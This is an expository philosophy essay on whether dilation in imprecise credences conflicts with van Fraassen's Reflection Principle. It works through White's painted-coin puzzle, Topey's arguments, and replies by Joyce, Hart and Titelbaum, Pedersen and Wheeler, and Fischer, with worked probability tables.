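# Dilation and van Fraassen's Reflection Principle for Imprecise Credences

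## Imprecise credences, Reflection and the coin case

A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, on a scale from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). The standard Bayesian theory of rational belief gives an agent exactly one such number for every proposition she can think about. A rival version allows imprecise credences, which means that an agent with little evidence may have a range of numbers instead. In this version, an agent can have a credence of exactly 1/2 that a fair coin will land heads and yet know in advance that this credence will spread over a wide range whatever she learns. This surprising consequence is called dilation. It seems to violate Reflection, Bas van Fraassen's 1984 principle that a rational agent's present credences should match the ones she expects to have later. In 2010 Roger White used a puzzle about a painted coin to argue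 from this conflict that imprecise credences are not rational. Philosophers still disagree about whether he was right.

### Sets of probability functions

In the standard model, a single probability function P describes the agent's whole state of opinion. When she learns a proposition E and nothing more, she updates by conditionalization. Her new credence in a proposition A is her old credence in A given E, written P(A | E), which equals P(A & E) divided by P(E).

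The imprecise model replaces the single probability function with a set of them, called the credal set. Many writers picture the functions in this set as members of a committee. Whatever all the members agree on is true of the agent, as Mahtani explains in *Imprecise Probabilities*. If every member gives heads a probability of 0.5, the agent's credence in heads is exactly 0.5. If every member makes snow in London more probable on New Year's Day than at midsummer, the agent also considers it more likely on New Year's Day. If the members assign different probabilities to a proposition, the agent has no single credence in it, only a value set containing all the probabilities they assign. The agent updates by conditionalizing each member separately, and the results make up the new credal set.

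A value set summarizes a credal set and leaves out some information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) gives the example of an urn with thirty red marbles and sixty more that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. The value sets for blue and yellow both contain everything from 0 to 2/3, but they don't show that the two probabilities add up to 2/3 for every member of the credal set.

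The case for imprecise credences rests on the difference between balanced evidence and no evidence. Suppose you are about to draw a ball from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. The standard model represents your credence in black by a single number, most naturally 1/2, since nothing favours either colour. It also assigns 1/2 to heads for someone who has watched a coin land heads in about half of a hundred tosses. James Joyce, the chief defender of imprecise credences in this dispute, thinks these are different states of opinion and that a credence should be no sharper than the evidence for it. That means exactly 1/2 for the coin and the whole interval [0, 1] for the urn. Other defenders of imprecise credences permit the interval but do not require it. Those who favour precise credences can reply that the two states differ in how easily new evidence changes the credence,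 since one more head will hardly sway someone who has seen a hundred tosses. This reply is fair but incomplete, because it does not explain why someone might reasonably prefer to bet on the coin.

### Reflection for a single function

Van Fraassen's principle concerns the attitude an agent should take to her own later opinions. Let P be her present credences and P+ her credences at some later time. Reflection requires that, for any proposition A and number r,

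P(A | P+(A) = r) = r.

Under van Fraassen's Reflection Principle, an agent's credence in A, on the supposition that her later credence in A will be r, should be r. If she does not know what her later credence will be, her present credence should equal the average of her possible later credences, each weighted by how likely she thinks it is.

Van Fraassen argued for this with a Dutch book, a series of bets that an agent who breaks the rule will find acceptable one by one and that together guarantee her a loss. A more direct argument also shows when the principle holds. Suppose the agent is about to find out which of several propositions B1, …, Bn is true, where exactly one of them must be. (Such a list is a partition, and each proposition on it is a cell.) Suppose too that she is certain she will learn the true cell and conditionalize on it. The law of total probability says that

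P(A) = P(B1)P(A | B1) + … + P(Bn)P(A | Bn).

Each P(A | Bi) is the credence she will have in A if Bi is the true cell, so the right-hand side is her expected later credence, and her present credence equals it. The conditional form also follows. If we suppose that her later credence will be r, we suppose that the true cell is one of those for which P(A | Bi) = r. Since A has probability r conditional on each of these cells, it also has probability r conditional on their union.

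Suppose your credence in rain is 0.3. You think there is a 0.25 chance that the barometer will fall, which would raise your credence to 0.9, and a 0.75 chance that it will not, which would lower your credence to 0.1. The weighted average of these possible credences is 0.225 + 0.075 = 0.3, your current credence. So you can expect your credence to change without expecting it to rise on balance. If every possible reading would give you the same credence, you must already have that credence.

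The assumption about conditionalizing matters because, without it, Reflection can require unreasonable credences. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects the counterexamples. In one, due to David Christensen, you are certain that you will take a drug that will make you 99 per cent confident that you can fly by flapping your arms. Reflection requires you to be 99 per cent confident of it now. In another, due to William Talbott, you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget the meal and remember only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires your current credence that you are eating spaghetti tonight to be 0.1.

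Briggs repairs Reflection with a principle called Qualified Reflection, which applies to an agent only if she is certain of two things. The first is that her later credence in A given each cell B will be the same as her present one, and the second is that any cell she comes to believe outright will be true. In short, she expects to conditionalize on truths. Briggs proves the qualified principle from the axioms of probability, using much the same sum as the one above, under the idealizations that the agent knows her own present credences, that her possible evidence forms a partition, and that she is certain conditionalization is the right way to update. Forgetting the spaghetti breaks the first condition. The drug breaks the first or the second, depending on whether it distorts her reasoning or gives her false evidence. Briggs argues that the Dutch book against an agent who breaks unqualified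 Reflection exposes only self-doubt, which is a lesser fault than incoherence.

The qualification may be close to what van Fraassen had in mind. Van Fraassen (1995) complained that the critics' examples mostly resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw a period of dysfunction once he could hear the sirens. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, reads the original principle as one about learning, or favourable changes of opinion generally. The qualification does not exempt an agent from Reflection merely because she expects to lose confidence. In one of Briggs's cases, a scientist expects that within three months she will come to doubt her great discovery, with good reason. Briggs holds that if the evidence the scientist foresees is genuine and not misleading, Reflection applies to her and she should be less confident today.

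### The coin and the five claims

In White's puzzle, your memory and judgement are sound. You have no evidence about a proposition p, but a friend knows whether it is true. She takes a coin you know to be fair, paints over both faces, and writes "p" on one and "not-p" on the other. She tells you that she put whichever is true on the heads side. She then tosses the coin in front of you, and it lands with "p" facing up. How confident should you now be in p, and how confident that the coin landed heads?

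C denotes your value sets before the toss, and C+ denotes your value sets after you see the label. In *Coin flips, credences, and the Reflection Principle* (2012), Topey sets out White's reasoning as five claims, each plausible.

1. C(p) = [0, 1]. You have no evidence about p, and on Joyce's view your opinion should then cover the whole range. White grants this only in order to refute it.
2. C(heads) = 1/2. The coin is fair, and David Lewis's Principal Principle tells you to match your credence to a chance you know, so long as you have no more direct evidence about the outcome.
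3. C+(p) = C+(heads). If p is true, "p" is on the heads side, so a coin showing "p" has landed heads. If the coin has landed heads, the label on top is the true one, so p is true. You are now certain that p and heads stand or fall together.
4. C+(p) = C(p). The toss of a coin has told you nothing about whether p is true.
5. C+(heads) = C(heads). You have seen a label, but you have no idea whether it is the true one, so it seems to tell you nothing about which face is up.

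These claims cannot all be true. The first and fourth imply that your later value set for p is [0, 1]. The third then implies that your later value set for heads is also [0, 1], and the fifth implies that your earlier value set for heads was the same, which contradicts the second. Topey notes that any spread in C(p) produces the same contradiction, and that White chose the extreme case of [0, 1] for simplicity.

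Hardly anyone disputes the second and third claims. White rejects the first. Anyone who keeps the first claim must reject either the fourth, by letting the credence in p sharpen to 1/2, or the fifth, by letting the credence in heads dilate to [0, 1].

### Why conditionalization leads to dilation

The usual rule for updating a credal set settles which of the two will move. When you see "p" on top, what you learn amounts to the biconditional p ≡ heads, the statement that p and heads are both true or both false. For any member P of your credal set:

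- P(heads | p ≡ heads) = P(heads & (p ≡ heads)) / P(p ≡ heads), by the definition of conditional probability.
- This equals P(heads & p) / (P(heads & p) + P(tails & not-p)), because the biconditional can be true in only two ways, heads with p or tails with not-p.
- This equals P(heads)P(p) / (P(heads)P(p) + P(tails)P(not-p)). Here we use independence: the member treats the toss as unconnected with p, and so multiplies the probabilities.
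- This equals ½P(p) / (½P(p) + ½(1 − P(p))). Here we use the fair coin, which gives heads and tails 1/2 each.
- The denominator comes to 1/2, and what remains is P(p).

So P(heads | p ≡ heads) = P(p). Topey points out that White leaves the independence step implicit, but also finds the step highly plausible. It is hard to see why a fair toss should be linked to something your friend knew about beforehand. If the coin lands with "not-p" on top, the same reasoning gives heads a probability of 1 − P(p).

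The result is less strange when you do have a view about p. Mahtani supposes that p is the proposition that you have just won the lottery. You are then almost sure that your friend wrote "not-p" on the heads side, so if the coin lands with "p" up, you will be almost sure that it landed tails. The label is evidence about the toss unless your initial credence in p is exactly 1/2, and that credence determines how strong the evidence is and which way it points.

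Now take three members of your credal set, which give p the probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8.

| Member's probability for p | For heads, before the toss | For heads, after "p" lands up | For heads, after "not-p" lands up | Average of the two results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

Every member assigns the two labels the same probability of landing up, so its expected later credence in heads is the plain average of its two possible later credences, which is 0.5. Each member therefore satisfies Reflection on its own. But the members that move to 0.2 and 0.8 if one label lands up swap values if the other does, so the value set for heads goes from {0.5} to {0.2, 0.5, 0.8} either way. With a member for every number between 0 and 1, it goes from {0.5} to [0, 1].

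This widening, which occurs whatever the result, is called dilation. Statisticians described it in the early 1990s, well before White's puzzle, and were not much troubled by it. It cannot happen to a single probability function, whose present value always lies between the values it might move to.

Conditionalization forbids sharpening your credence in p to 1/2 while leaving your credence in heads unchanged. By the same calculation, P(p | p ≡ heads) is ½P(p) divided by 1/2, which is P(p). A member that assigned p a probability of 0.2 therefore still assigns it 0.2 after you see the label. To reach 1/2, you would have to raise that member's probability to 0.5 without any updating rule to justify it, or discard every member that did not start at 0.5. Discarding them seems arbitrary, because every member assigned the observed label the same probability, 1/2, so the observation counts against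 none of them. Sharpening also creates a difficulty under Reflection, because you know before the toss that you would sharpen to 1/2 whichever label came up. You should therefore have started with a credence of 1/2 in p, contrary to the first claim.

### White's objection from Reflection

White uses that last argument against dilation. Before the toss, you know that the coin will show either "p" or "not-p", and that in either case you will conditionalize and your credence in heads will then be [0, 1]. By Reflection, it should be [0, 1] now. But you know that the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet, so it would be absurd to give up a credence of 1/2 in heads because somebody has painted it.

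The qualifications to Reflection seem to offer no way out. You expect to see the label clearly and respond to it correctly, without being drugged, forgetting anything or receiving false evidence. Topey argues that any sensible revision of the principle, including Briggs's, will agree with van Fraassen's original in a case like this one. A defender of dilation has a more promising reply, which is that van Fraassen wrote his principle for single numbers, and its proof from the law of total probability concerns a single function. White applies the principle to a set of values. Each member of the credal set satisfies Reflection, but this does not carry over to the set of their values. Joyce's answer starts from this point and claims that the two dilated states are different states of opinion about heads. White also has other objections, including some about how a dilated agent would bet.

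The argument also works with another person in place of your later self. Suppose the coin has landed and an onlooker has seen the label, but you have not. She also knows everything you know about p and the coin, and she reasons as well as you do. You can work out that her credence in heads is [0, 1], because it would be [0, 1] whichever label she saw. Ordinarily you would defer to someone who has all your evidence and more, and who makes no mistakes with it. If you defer to her here, you give up your credence of 1/2 in heads, even though the coin is fair and you have not seen its label.

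## Topey's argument that dilation violates Reflection

Joyce replies to White that you cannot defer to your later credence in heads because you do not know before the toss what it will be. You know that its value set will be [0, 1], but two different credal sets can share a value set, and the label determines which of them you will have. For instance, a member that gives p 0.8 will give heads 0.8 after "p" and 0.2 after "not-p". Joyce calls the two later states complementary because whatever probability a member gives heads after one label, it gives tails after the other. In a passage that Eva and Stern quote at length in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, Joyce writes that "you will inhabit an imprecise state either way", but that which state it is depends on what you learn. If you cannot foresee a single attitude to heads, there is none for you to adopt in advance under Reflection.

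The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that some of your opinions were already imprecise before you saw the label. The members agree about heads but disagree about whether the coin will land heads with "p" on top. That happens exactly when heads and p are both true, so each member gives it half the probability they give p, and the set of values is [0, 0.5]. Seeing the label extends this existing disagreement to heads.

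The encyclopedia also correctly observes that the two later credal sets differ because the members of one are certain that "p" landed up and the members of the other are certain that it did not. But this cannot be the whole answer. Any two pieces of evidence leave you certain of different things, and if that were enough to suspend Reflection, the principle would hardly ever apply. Joyce needs to show a difference in your attitude to heads in particular.

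### The Birthday Predicament

Topey argues that the difference Joyce relies on also occurs between precise states, where nobody thinks it suspends Reflection. After you see "p", your credence in heads given p is 1, and after you see "not-p", your credence in heads given not-p is 1. These are conditional credences, which are separate from how confident you are in heads itself.

In the Birthday Predicament, Mark drank too much at his birthday party and cannot remember who came. His credence is 0.3 that Amanda was there, 0.7 that Becky was and 0.7 that Carl was. Jill remembers everything, and she promises to tell him tomorrow either that Amanda and Becky were together at the party or that Amanda and Carl were. Topey treats each report as a biconditional, so that the two people named either both came or both stayed away. Given either biconditional, Mark's credence that Amanda came is 0.5. He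 therefore expects to have that credence tomorrow whatever Jill tells him, and Topey concludes that he should adopt it today, even though the two reports would leave him with different conditional credences.

My own calculation gives a different number. Suppose the guests decided independently whether to come, and Jill picks a report at random if both are true. The conditional credences are then correct. The probability that Amanda and Becky both came is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, and the probability that both stayed away is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so Amanda's presence has probability 0.5 given that one of these happened. But both biconditionals can be true at once, so they do not form a partition. When Jill speaks, Mark learns both that the biconditional she reports is true and that she chose to report it.

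He also learns from her plan that at least one of the biconditionals is true, since she could not carry it out otherwise. So Amanda did not come alone, and Becky and Carl did not both come without her, which leaves six combinations.

| Who came | Probability | Probability that this happened and Jill names Amanda and Becky | Probability that this happened and Jill names Amanda and Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
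| All three | 0.147 | 0.0735 | 0.0735 |
| Amanda and Becky | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0 |
| Amanda and Carl | 0.063 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Becky only | 0.147 | 0 | 0.147 |
| Carl only | 0.147 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Nobody | 0.063 | 0.0315 | 0.0315 |
| Total | 0.63 | 0.315 | 0.315 |

The first three rows are the cases in which Amanda came. Once Mark knows the plan, his credence that she came should be 0.273/0.63, or about 0.433. After either report it should be 0.1365/0.315, which is also about 0.433.

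The mistake does not damage the structure of the argument. If Jill names Amanda and Becky, Mark's credence that Amanda came will be 1 given that Becky did and 1/3 given that Carl did. If she names Amanda and Carl, these two values are swapped. His present credence still matches his later one. The coin case provides a simpler example if the agent's credence in p is exactly 1/2. As Eva and Stern point out for a similar game with two coins, such an agent stays at 1/2 whichever biconditional she learns. Her two later states differ in the same conditional credences as yours do, but she still satisfies Reflection.

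So a difference in conditional credences is not enough to make Reflection inapplicable. But Joyce can appeal to another difference between the imprecise case and these precise cases. Mark's single probability function gives Amanda's presence the same probability after either report. In your credal set, every member that starts with a probability for p other than 1/2 gives heads different probabilities after "p" and "not-p".

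### The proof about p and not-p

Topey's second argument is that anyone who accepts Joyce's answer must accept that your credence in p before the toss differs from your credence in not-p. In the proof, D(x) stands for your credence in x before the toss, without assuming that value sets capture everything about a credence. D1 stands for your credences if "p" lands up, D2 for your credences if "not-p" lands up, and D+ for whichever of these you end up with.

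- (A) D1(heads) ≠ D2(heads). This is Joyce's claim, which the proof assumes in order to refute it.
- (B) D1(heads) = D1(p), because after seeing "p" you are certain that heads and p are both true or both false.
- (C) D2(heads) = D2(not-p), because after seeing "not-p" you are certain of the same thing about heads and not-p.
- (D) D1(p) ≠ D2(not-p), from (A), (B) and (C).
- (E) D+(p) = D(p), because the toss tells you nothing about whether p is true.
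- (F) D+(not-p) = D(not-p), because it tells you nothing about not-p either.
- (G) D1(p) = D(p), from (E).
- (H) D2(not-p) = D(not-p), from (F).
- (I) D(p) ≠ D(not-p), from (D), (G) and (H).

Joyce seems committed to (E), because he has written that every member gives p the same probability after the label as before. Yet before the toss you have no evidence for either p or not-p. If the evidence determines which credence is rational, you should have the same credence in both, and (I) is false. Topey concludes that Joyce must give up (A), and that Reflection then applies.

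### Two meanings of "same credence"

For a precise agent, having the same credence in two propositions means giving them the same number. For an imprecise agent, it can mean that the two propositions have the same value set, or that every probability function in the agent's credal set gives them equal probabilities. The proof looks different once we separate these meanings. This way of testing the proof is not taken from Joyce.

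If "same credence" means "same value set", then (A) is false, because the value set for heads is [0, 1] after either label. Joyce can accept this, because the complementarity answer claims only that the value sets leave out something that matters to Reflection, not that they differ. To refute that answer, Topey would have to show that Reflection should apply to value sets, which is the point in dispute.

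Now suppose that "same credence" means that every member gives equal probabilities. Then (A) is true, since the member that assigns p a probability of 0.8 gives heads 0.8 after one label and 0.2 after the other. The remaining steps follow, and (I) is true as well. But (I) then means only that at least one member gives p and not-p different probabilities, and so gives p a probability other than 1/2. This is true of anyone with an imprecise credence in p, so it is not an absurd consequence of Joyce's answer.

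This second meaning has a basis in a popular view that Eva and Stern describe. On that view, an agent is at least as confident in one proposition as in another if every member gives it at least as high a probability. She is equally confident in the two exactly when every member gives them equal probabilities. If some members give the first a higher probability and others the second, the two are incomparable for her. Before the toss, you are equally confident in heads and tails, while p and not-p are incomparable for you.

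Identical evidence does have identical effects, but the symmetry is in the credal set as a whole rather than in each member. For every member that gives p 0.8 and not-p 0.2, another gives p 0.2 and not-p 0.8, so swapping p and not-p throughout leaves the set unchanged. Requiring each member to be symmetric in this way would amount to requiring a precise credence of 1/2.

Eva and Stern give a reason not to require equal confidence whenever evidence is lacking. Suppose you have no evidence about two propositions, p and q. You would have to be equally confident in each of the four combinations, including "p and q" and "q without p". But you could also divide the possibilities into three: p, "q without p" and neither. You would then have to be equally confident in p and in "q without p". It follows that you would be equally confident in p and in "p and q", although p could be true without q.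 A defender of precise credences can reasonably reply that the threefold division is unfair, because p covers two of the four combinations. But then lack of evidence alone does not settle which propositions deserve equal confidence.

Topey anticipates that Joyce might defend (I), but doubts that any reasonable standard would make it true. It would be much too strict to say that your credences in p and not-p differ merely because the two are not true in the same circumstances. By that standard, you could never have the same imprecise credence in two propositions q and r unless you were certain that q ≡ r.

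The member-by-member standard does not have this consequence. Suppose you draw two balls, with replacement, from an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion. Let q be the proposition that the first ball is black and r that the second is. Whatever the urn contains, q and r are equally likely, so every member should give them equal probabilities. Your credences in q and r are then imprecise but the same, even on the stricter meaning. Yet you are far from certain that q ≡ r. A member that assigns probability 1 to a fifth of the balls being black gives q and r a probability of 0.2 each, and gives a probability of 0.32 to the two balls having different colours. The standard also gives the right answer for heads and tails, which Topey uses as a further test, because every member gives each of them 1/2 even though they can never be true together.

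If you drew the two balls from separate urns instead, the value sets could be the same, but you would no longer be equally confident in q and r. Suppose someone offers you a choice between £1 if the first ball is black and £1.01 if the second is. With one urn, every member assigns a higher expected value to the £1.01 bet. With two urns, some members assign a much higher probability to the first ball being black, and so a higher expected value to the £1 bet. The distinction between the two meanings therefore affects what you have reason to do.

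### What the two later states describe

Topey's best remaining point is that the committee's members are probability functions, which have no identity apart from the probabilities they assign. Suppose a committee has just two members, which agree about every other basic proposition, but one gives q probability 0.7 and the other gives it 0.3. If they swapped these values, the committee would be the same as before. So it is unclear what it means to say that "the same member" gives heads probability 0.8 after one label and 0.2 after the other.

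On Joyce's view, believers make judgements such as that one proposition is more likely than another, or that two propositions are independent. The credal set represents these judgements abstractly, and believers don't keep track of the infinitely many functions in it. *The Dispositional Account of Credence* asks what each function represents in reality, and suggests that a defender of the standard view could reasonably answer that the functions represent the agent's state jointly, not one by one. But if so, Joyce has to find something in the agent's state of mind, and not just in the histories of individual functions, that makes her attitude to heads after one label different from her attitude after the other.

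Part of the difference is present before the toss. Each member already assigns a probability to heads given that "p" lands up and another to heads given that "not-p" lands up, and the two add up to 1. We can describe this without following any member through time. You already have a real opinion about how the labels bear on heads, because you think that if one label is evidence for heads, the other is equally strong evidence against it, though you have no view about which is which.

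After the toss, a difference in your attitude to heads itself is harder to find. Your value set for heads is the same whichever label you saw, so a bet on heads alone would look the same to you. But the label changes how you connect heads with p. Joyce can say that this connection is part of your attitude to heads, while Topey can reply that precise agents also have such connections and that Reflection ignores them. The proof does not settle this disagreement, because the answer depends on which features of a later attitude an agent ought to defer to.

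Eva and Stern are undecided. But if you know that your later self will have no view about whether heads is more likely than tails, they think you have a compelling reason to defer to her and have no view now, even if you cannot foresee how she will compare heads with other propositions. They report that Joyce prefers a version of Reflection based on the expectations that all members of your credal set share. Since every member expects its later probability for heads to be 1/2, that version lets you keep your credence of 1/2.

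### The choice Topey leaves

Topey concludes that defenders of imprecise credences must either reject Reflection in the coin case and explain why it fails there, or find a special feature of the case that makes a precise credence in p rational.

Eva and Stern explore limiting Reflection to the definite judgements you know your later self will make. Ignoring such a judgement seems plainly wrong. But if your later self has no idea whether heads is more likely than tails, you do not contradict her by keeping your own opinion. She has no idea, however, because she has responded rationally to more evidence than you have, and that is normally a reason to defer to her.

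In support of a precise credence in p, Topey mentions a suggestion that Scott Sturgeon made in conversation without fully endorsing it. When the evidence, or the lack of it, supports an imprecise credence that is symmetrical around a single value, a principle of indifference might sharpen the credence to that value. In the coin case, your credence in p would be 1/2, and your credence in heads would stay at 1/2 whichever label you saw.

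Symmetry matters to White's argument. If your value set for p were [0.1, 0.8], your value set for heads would become [0.1, 0.8] after "p" and [0.2, 0.9] after "not-p". Your credence in heads would still dilate, but you could not know in advance which value set to adopt. However, the suggestion that symmetry requires a credence of exactly 1/2 in p has a serious drawback. Joyce's urn of black and white balls in unknown proportion is just as symmetrical as the coin case, so your credence in drawing a black ball would also have to be exactly 1/2. Joyce defends imprecise credences partly to avoid that result.

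## Hart and Titelbaum's reply about learning a biconditional

White argues against dilation by appealing to Reflection and to a simpler intuition about known chances. You know that the coin is fair, and the label seems to give you no information about how it landed, so it seems wrong for your credence in heads to change, whatever you expected beforehand.

In *Intuitive Dilation?* (2015), Casey Hart and Michael Titelbaum reply that we should expect the coin case to seem strange because it involves learning a biconditional. Learning a biconditional has surprising effects on precise credences too, so they conclude that the strangeness is no reason to reject imprecise ones.

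### Surprising results with precise credences

In Hart and Titelbaum's example, At the Races, someone tosses a fair coin and six horses run a race. You know nothing about the horses, so your credence that one of them, Speedy, will win is 1/6. You then learn that Speedy won if and only if the coin landed heads. You must now have the same credence in both propositions, and 1/2 may seem right because you know the chance of heads, while the 1/6 came from ignorance.

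Your credence in heads should fall to 1/6. Before you learned the biconditional, your credence that the coin landed heads and Speedy won was 1/12, and your credence that it landed tails and Speedy lost was 5/12. The biconditional leaves only these two possibilities, and the first has one sixth of their combined credence.

In general, suppose two propositions are independent and your credences in them are x and y. After you learn that they stand or fall together, your credence in each should be

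xy / (xy + (1 − x)(1 − y)).

The numerator is the probability that both are true, and the denominator adds the probability that both are false.

| First credence | Second credence | Both true | Both false | New credence in each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.36 | 0.16 | about 0.69 |
| 1/2 (heads) | 1/6 (Speedy) | 1/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |
| 0.5 (heads) | 0.9 (p) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.9 |

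The second row is odd for a different reason. You were equally confident in the two propositions, yet learning that they have the same truth value makes you more confident in both.

The pattern is easier to see with odds, your credence in a proposition divided by your credence in its negation. When you learn the biconditional, your new odds on each proposition are the product of your old odds on the two. If both credences are 0.6, the odds on each are 1.5, so the new odds are 2.25, a credence of about 0.69. A credence of 1/2 gives odds of 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. So when one of the propositions is that a fair coin landed heads, your credence in heads moves to your credence in the other proposition, which stays the same. This holds whether the 1/2 comes from a known chance or from a guess.

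This reply is a good answer to the known-chance objection. If your credence in p is 0.9, seeing the label "p" should raise your credence in heads to 0.9, and seeing "not-p" should lower it to 0.1. This doesn't violate the Principal Principle, and neither does Mahtani's lottery case. So knowing that a coin is fair does not by itself make the label irrelevant.

A defender of White could keep the intuition and revise the credences instead. If learning the biconditional must leave your credence in heads at 1/2, the formula implies that your credence in p was already 1/2, and the intuition becomes an argument for a precise credence in p. This cannot hold for every proposition, since you would need a credence of 1/2 in each of six horses winning a race that only one can win. The defender can consistently reply that knowing there are six runners is already evidence about Speedy, whereas you have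 no evidence about p. But the label is then irrelevant only for someone who already has a credence of 1/2 in p, so the intuition cannot count as independent evidence against people who deny that you should have that credence.

### The limits of the comparison

The reply is much weaker against the argument from Reflection. Learning a biconditional can change a precise credence in surprising ways, but you can't foresee that the credence will move to the same new value whichever biconditional you learn. Suppose a friend is going to tell you either that Speedy won if and only if the coin landed heads, or that Speedy won if and only if it landed tails. The first report would change your credence in heads to 1/6, and the second would change it to 5/6. You consider the reports equally likely, so your expected credence is still 1/2.

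The same is true of the first row of the table. Your credence in the biconditional is 0.42, and learning it would raise your credence in the first proposition from 0.3 to 0.5. But if you learned that the biconditional was false, that credence would fall to 0.09/0.58, or about 0.16. The average, weighted by how likely you think each result is, is 0.21 + 0.09 = 0.3.

In White's case, you foresee the value set [0, 1] whichever label lands up. Topey relies on this feature, which none of the precise examples has. Hart and Titelbaum's comparison therefore does not refute the argument from Reflection.

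Someone with a credence of 0.9 in p can explain why "p" favours heads, but you can't, because you have no view about p. A critic might say that this makes your change of credence odder than hers. The best response is that you don't know how the label bears on heads, which is different from knowing that it doesn't.

### Dependence between the toss and the label

The members of your credal set differ on whether heads is independent of "p" landing up. A member that assigns p probability x assigns x/2 to the coin landing heads with "p" up, and 1/2 each to heads and to "p" landing up. Independence would require the joint probability to be 1/4, and x/2 equals 1/4 only when x is 1/2. So the toss is independent of p on every member, but heads is independent of "p" landing up only on a member that assigns p probability 1/2.

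Pedersen and Wheeler, in *Demystifying Dilation*, measure this dependence by dividing the probability of the combination by the product of the separate probabilities. A ratio of 1 means independence. Here the ratio is 2x. For a member that assigns p a probability of 0.2, the ratio is 0.4, so "p" is evidence against heads. For a member that assigns p a probability of 0.8, the ratio is 1.6, so "p" is evidence for heads.

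Hart and Titelbaum use results that Seidenfeld and Wasserman published in 1993 to argue that dilation requires dependence of this kind. If heads is independent of each label according to every member, then conditioning on the label leaves each member's probability for heads unchanged, and the value set stays the same. When dilation does happen, the evidence must have counted against the proposition for the members now at the bottom of the value set, lowering their probabilities, and in favour of it for those now at the top, raising theirs.

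Pedersen and Wheeler also proposed an exact condition for when dilation occurs, in terms of the members near the two ends of the range. Nielsen and Stewart, in *Counterexamples to Some Characterizations of Dilation*, showed that the condition does not hold in general. Pedersen and Wheeler (2019), in *Dilation and Asymmetric Relevance*, acknowledged a counterexample and made a minor repair. The dispute does not affect the point about independence, which needs only the short argument above.

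So on almost every member of the credal set that White gives you, the label is relevant to heads, contrary to his intuition. This supports Hart and Titelbaum. The result seems so odd because the toss is independent of p on every member, and it is easy to mistakenly infer from this that the label is irrelevant to heads.

In Pedersen and Wheeler's version of the case, p is the proposition that a second coin, of unknown bias, landed heads, and you learn whether the two coins match. They agree with Joyce that the first toss and the announcement are dependent, but still agree with White that the announcement need not change your credence in the first toss. With a single probability function, these claims would contradict each other. For a set of functions, Pedersen and Wheeler distinguish independence, which concerns every function in the set, from irrelevance, which requires only that the upper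 and lower bounds of the value set stay the same. Irrelevance can also hold in only one direction. In their model, the announcement leaves your credence in heads on the first coin at 1/2, but seeing the first coin would dilate your credence that the two coins match.

The cost of this model is that no single credal set can produce it by conditionalization while your credence in p remains imprecise. Suppose a member would keep heads at 1/2 after either label. There are two ways for p to be true: the coin lands heads with "p" up, or it lands tails with "not-p" up. The member's probability for p is therefore

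½P("p" up) + ½P("not-p" up) = ½.

If every member of the set keeps heads at 1/2, every member assigns p exactly 1/2. This calculation does not assume that the toss is independent of p, so dropping that assumption would not help. Pedersen and Wheeler accept that they must construct the set one way to ask how the announcement bears on the first toss, and another way to ask how the first toss bears on the announcement.

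They use a series of bets to defend keeping your credence at 1/2. Whenever the coins match, you guess which face is up, and you win €1 if you are right and lose €1 if you are wrong. If you choose your guesses by flipping another fair coin, your expected gain is zero whatever the bias of the second coin. But this argument supports randomizing your guesses, not having a credence of 1/2. If your credence in heads were 1/2, you would think it just as good to guess heads every time, and doing so would lose you money steadily if the second coin favoured tails.

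### Other update rules and restricted credal sets

In *Uncertainty, learning, and the “Problem” of dilation*, Bradley and Steele consider avoiding or reducing dilation either by changing the rule for updating a credal set or by allowing only credal sets that cannot dilate.

Some existing alternative rules could let you keep your credence of 1/2 in heads. As Pedersen and Wheeler describe them, Henry Kyburg's theory always selects the most precise estimate available, and Grünwald and Halpern (2004) propose a test of whether updating a given hypothesis on a given piece of evidence is worthwhile. With either kind of rule, you give up conditionalization, at least sometimes. Grünwald and Halpern's proposal also relies on probabilities of probabilities, which are hard to interpret.

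A new rule would also have to give p the same value set as heads. If the rule sets your credence in p to 1/2, it faces the same objection from Reflection as any other way of sharpening that credence. And a rule that never let a precise credence become imprecise would make you ignore good evidence. If your value set for p were [0.8, 0.9], "p" would be strong evidence for heads according to every member, and it would be perverse to keep your credence in heads at 1/2 just because the new value set is wider.

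You can keep conditionalization by restricting the credal sets, and at first the restriction looks mild. If your value set for p is [0.6, 0.9], your value set for heads becomes [0.6, 0.9] after "p" and [0.1, 0.4] after "not-p". Both are wider than a single point, but neither contains 1/2, and you can't tell in advance which you will have. So it might seem enough to forbid value sets with numbers on both sides of 1/2, which would already exclude Joyce's [0, 1].

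The restriction would have to go further, however. Suppose your friend also spins a wheel that you know has a 2/3 chance of stopping on red, and hides the result. Let q be the proposition that p is true and the wheel stopped on red. Each member's probability for q is 2/3 of its probability for p, so your value set for q is [0.4, 0.6]. If your friend labels the coin with "q" and "not-q", your credence in heads will dilate from 1/2 to [0.4, 0.6] whichever label lands up. With a suitable wheel, and with not-p in place of p where necessary, the same method works for any interval. A restriction strong enough to prevent dilation in all these cases would leave you with no imprecise credences at all. The method also shows that White's argument does not require your initial value set for p to be symmetrical.

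### Fischer's time-slice view

Fischer (2025), in *Time-slice Bayesianism as a potential solution to the problem of dilation*, responds to White and Topey with a different account of what credences are. On the usual view, you get today's credences by updating yesterday's on what you have learned since. Fischer proposes that today's credences depend only on your total evidence today and a fundamental prior set of credences. All your credences are then conditional on some body of evidence, and the relations between evidence and credence do not change over time.

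Dilation then no longer looks like it makes a reasonable opinion worse. The prior set supports a credence of 1/2 in heads given only that the coin is fair, and a value set of [0, 1] given that the coin is fair and "p" is on top. It is less surprising that these differ, since they are conditional on different information. Fischer claims that this greatly weakens the intuitive appeal of the counterexamples.

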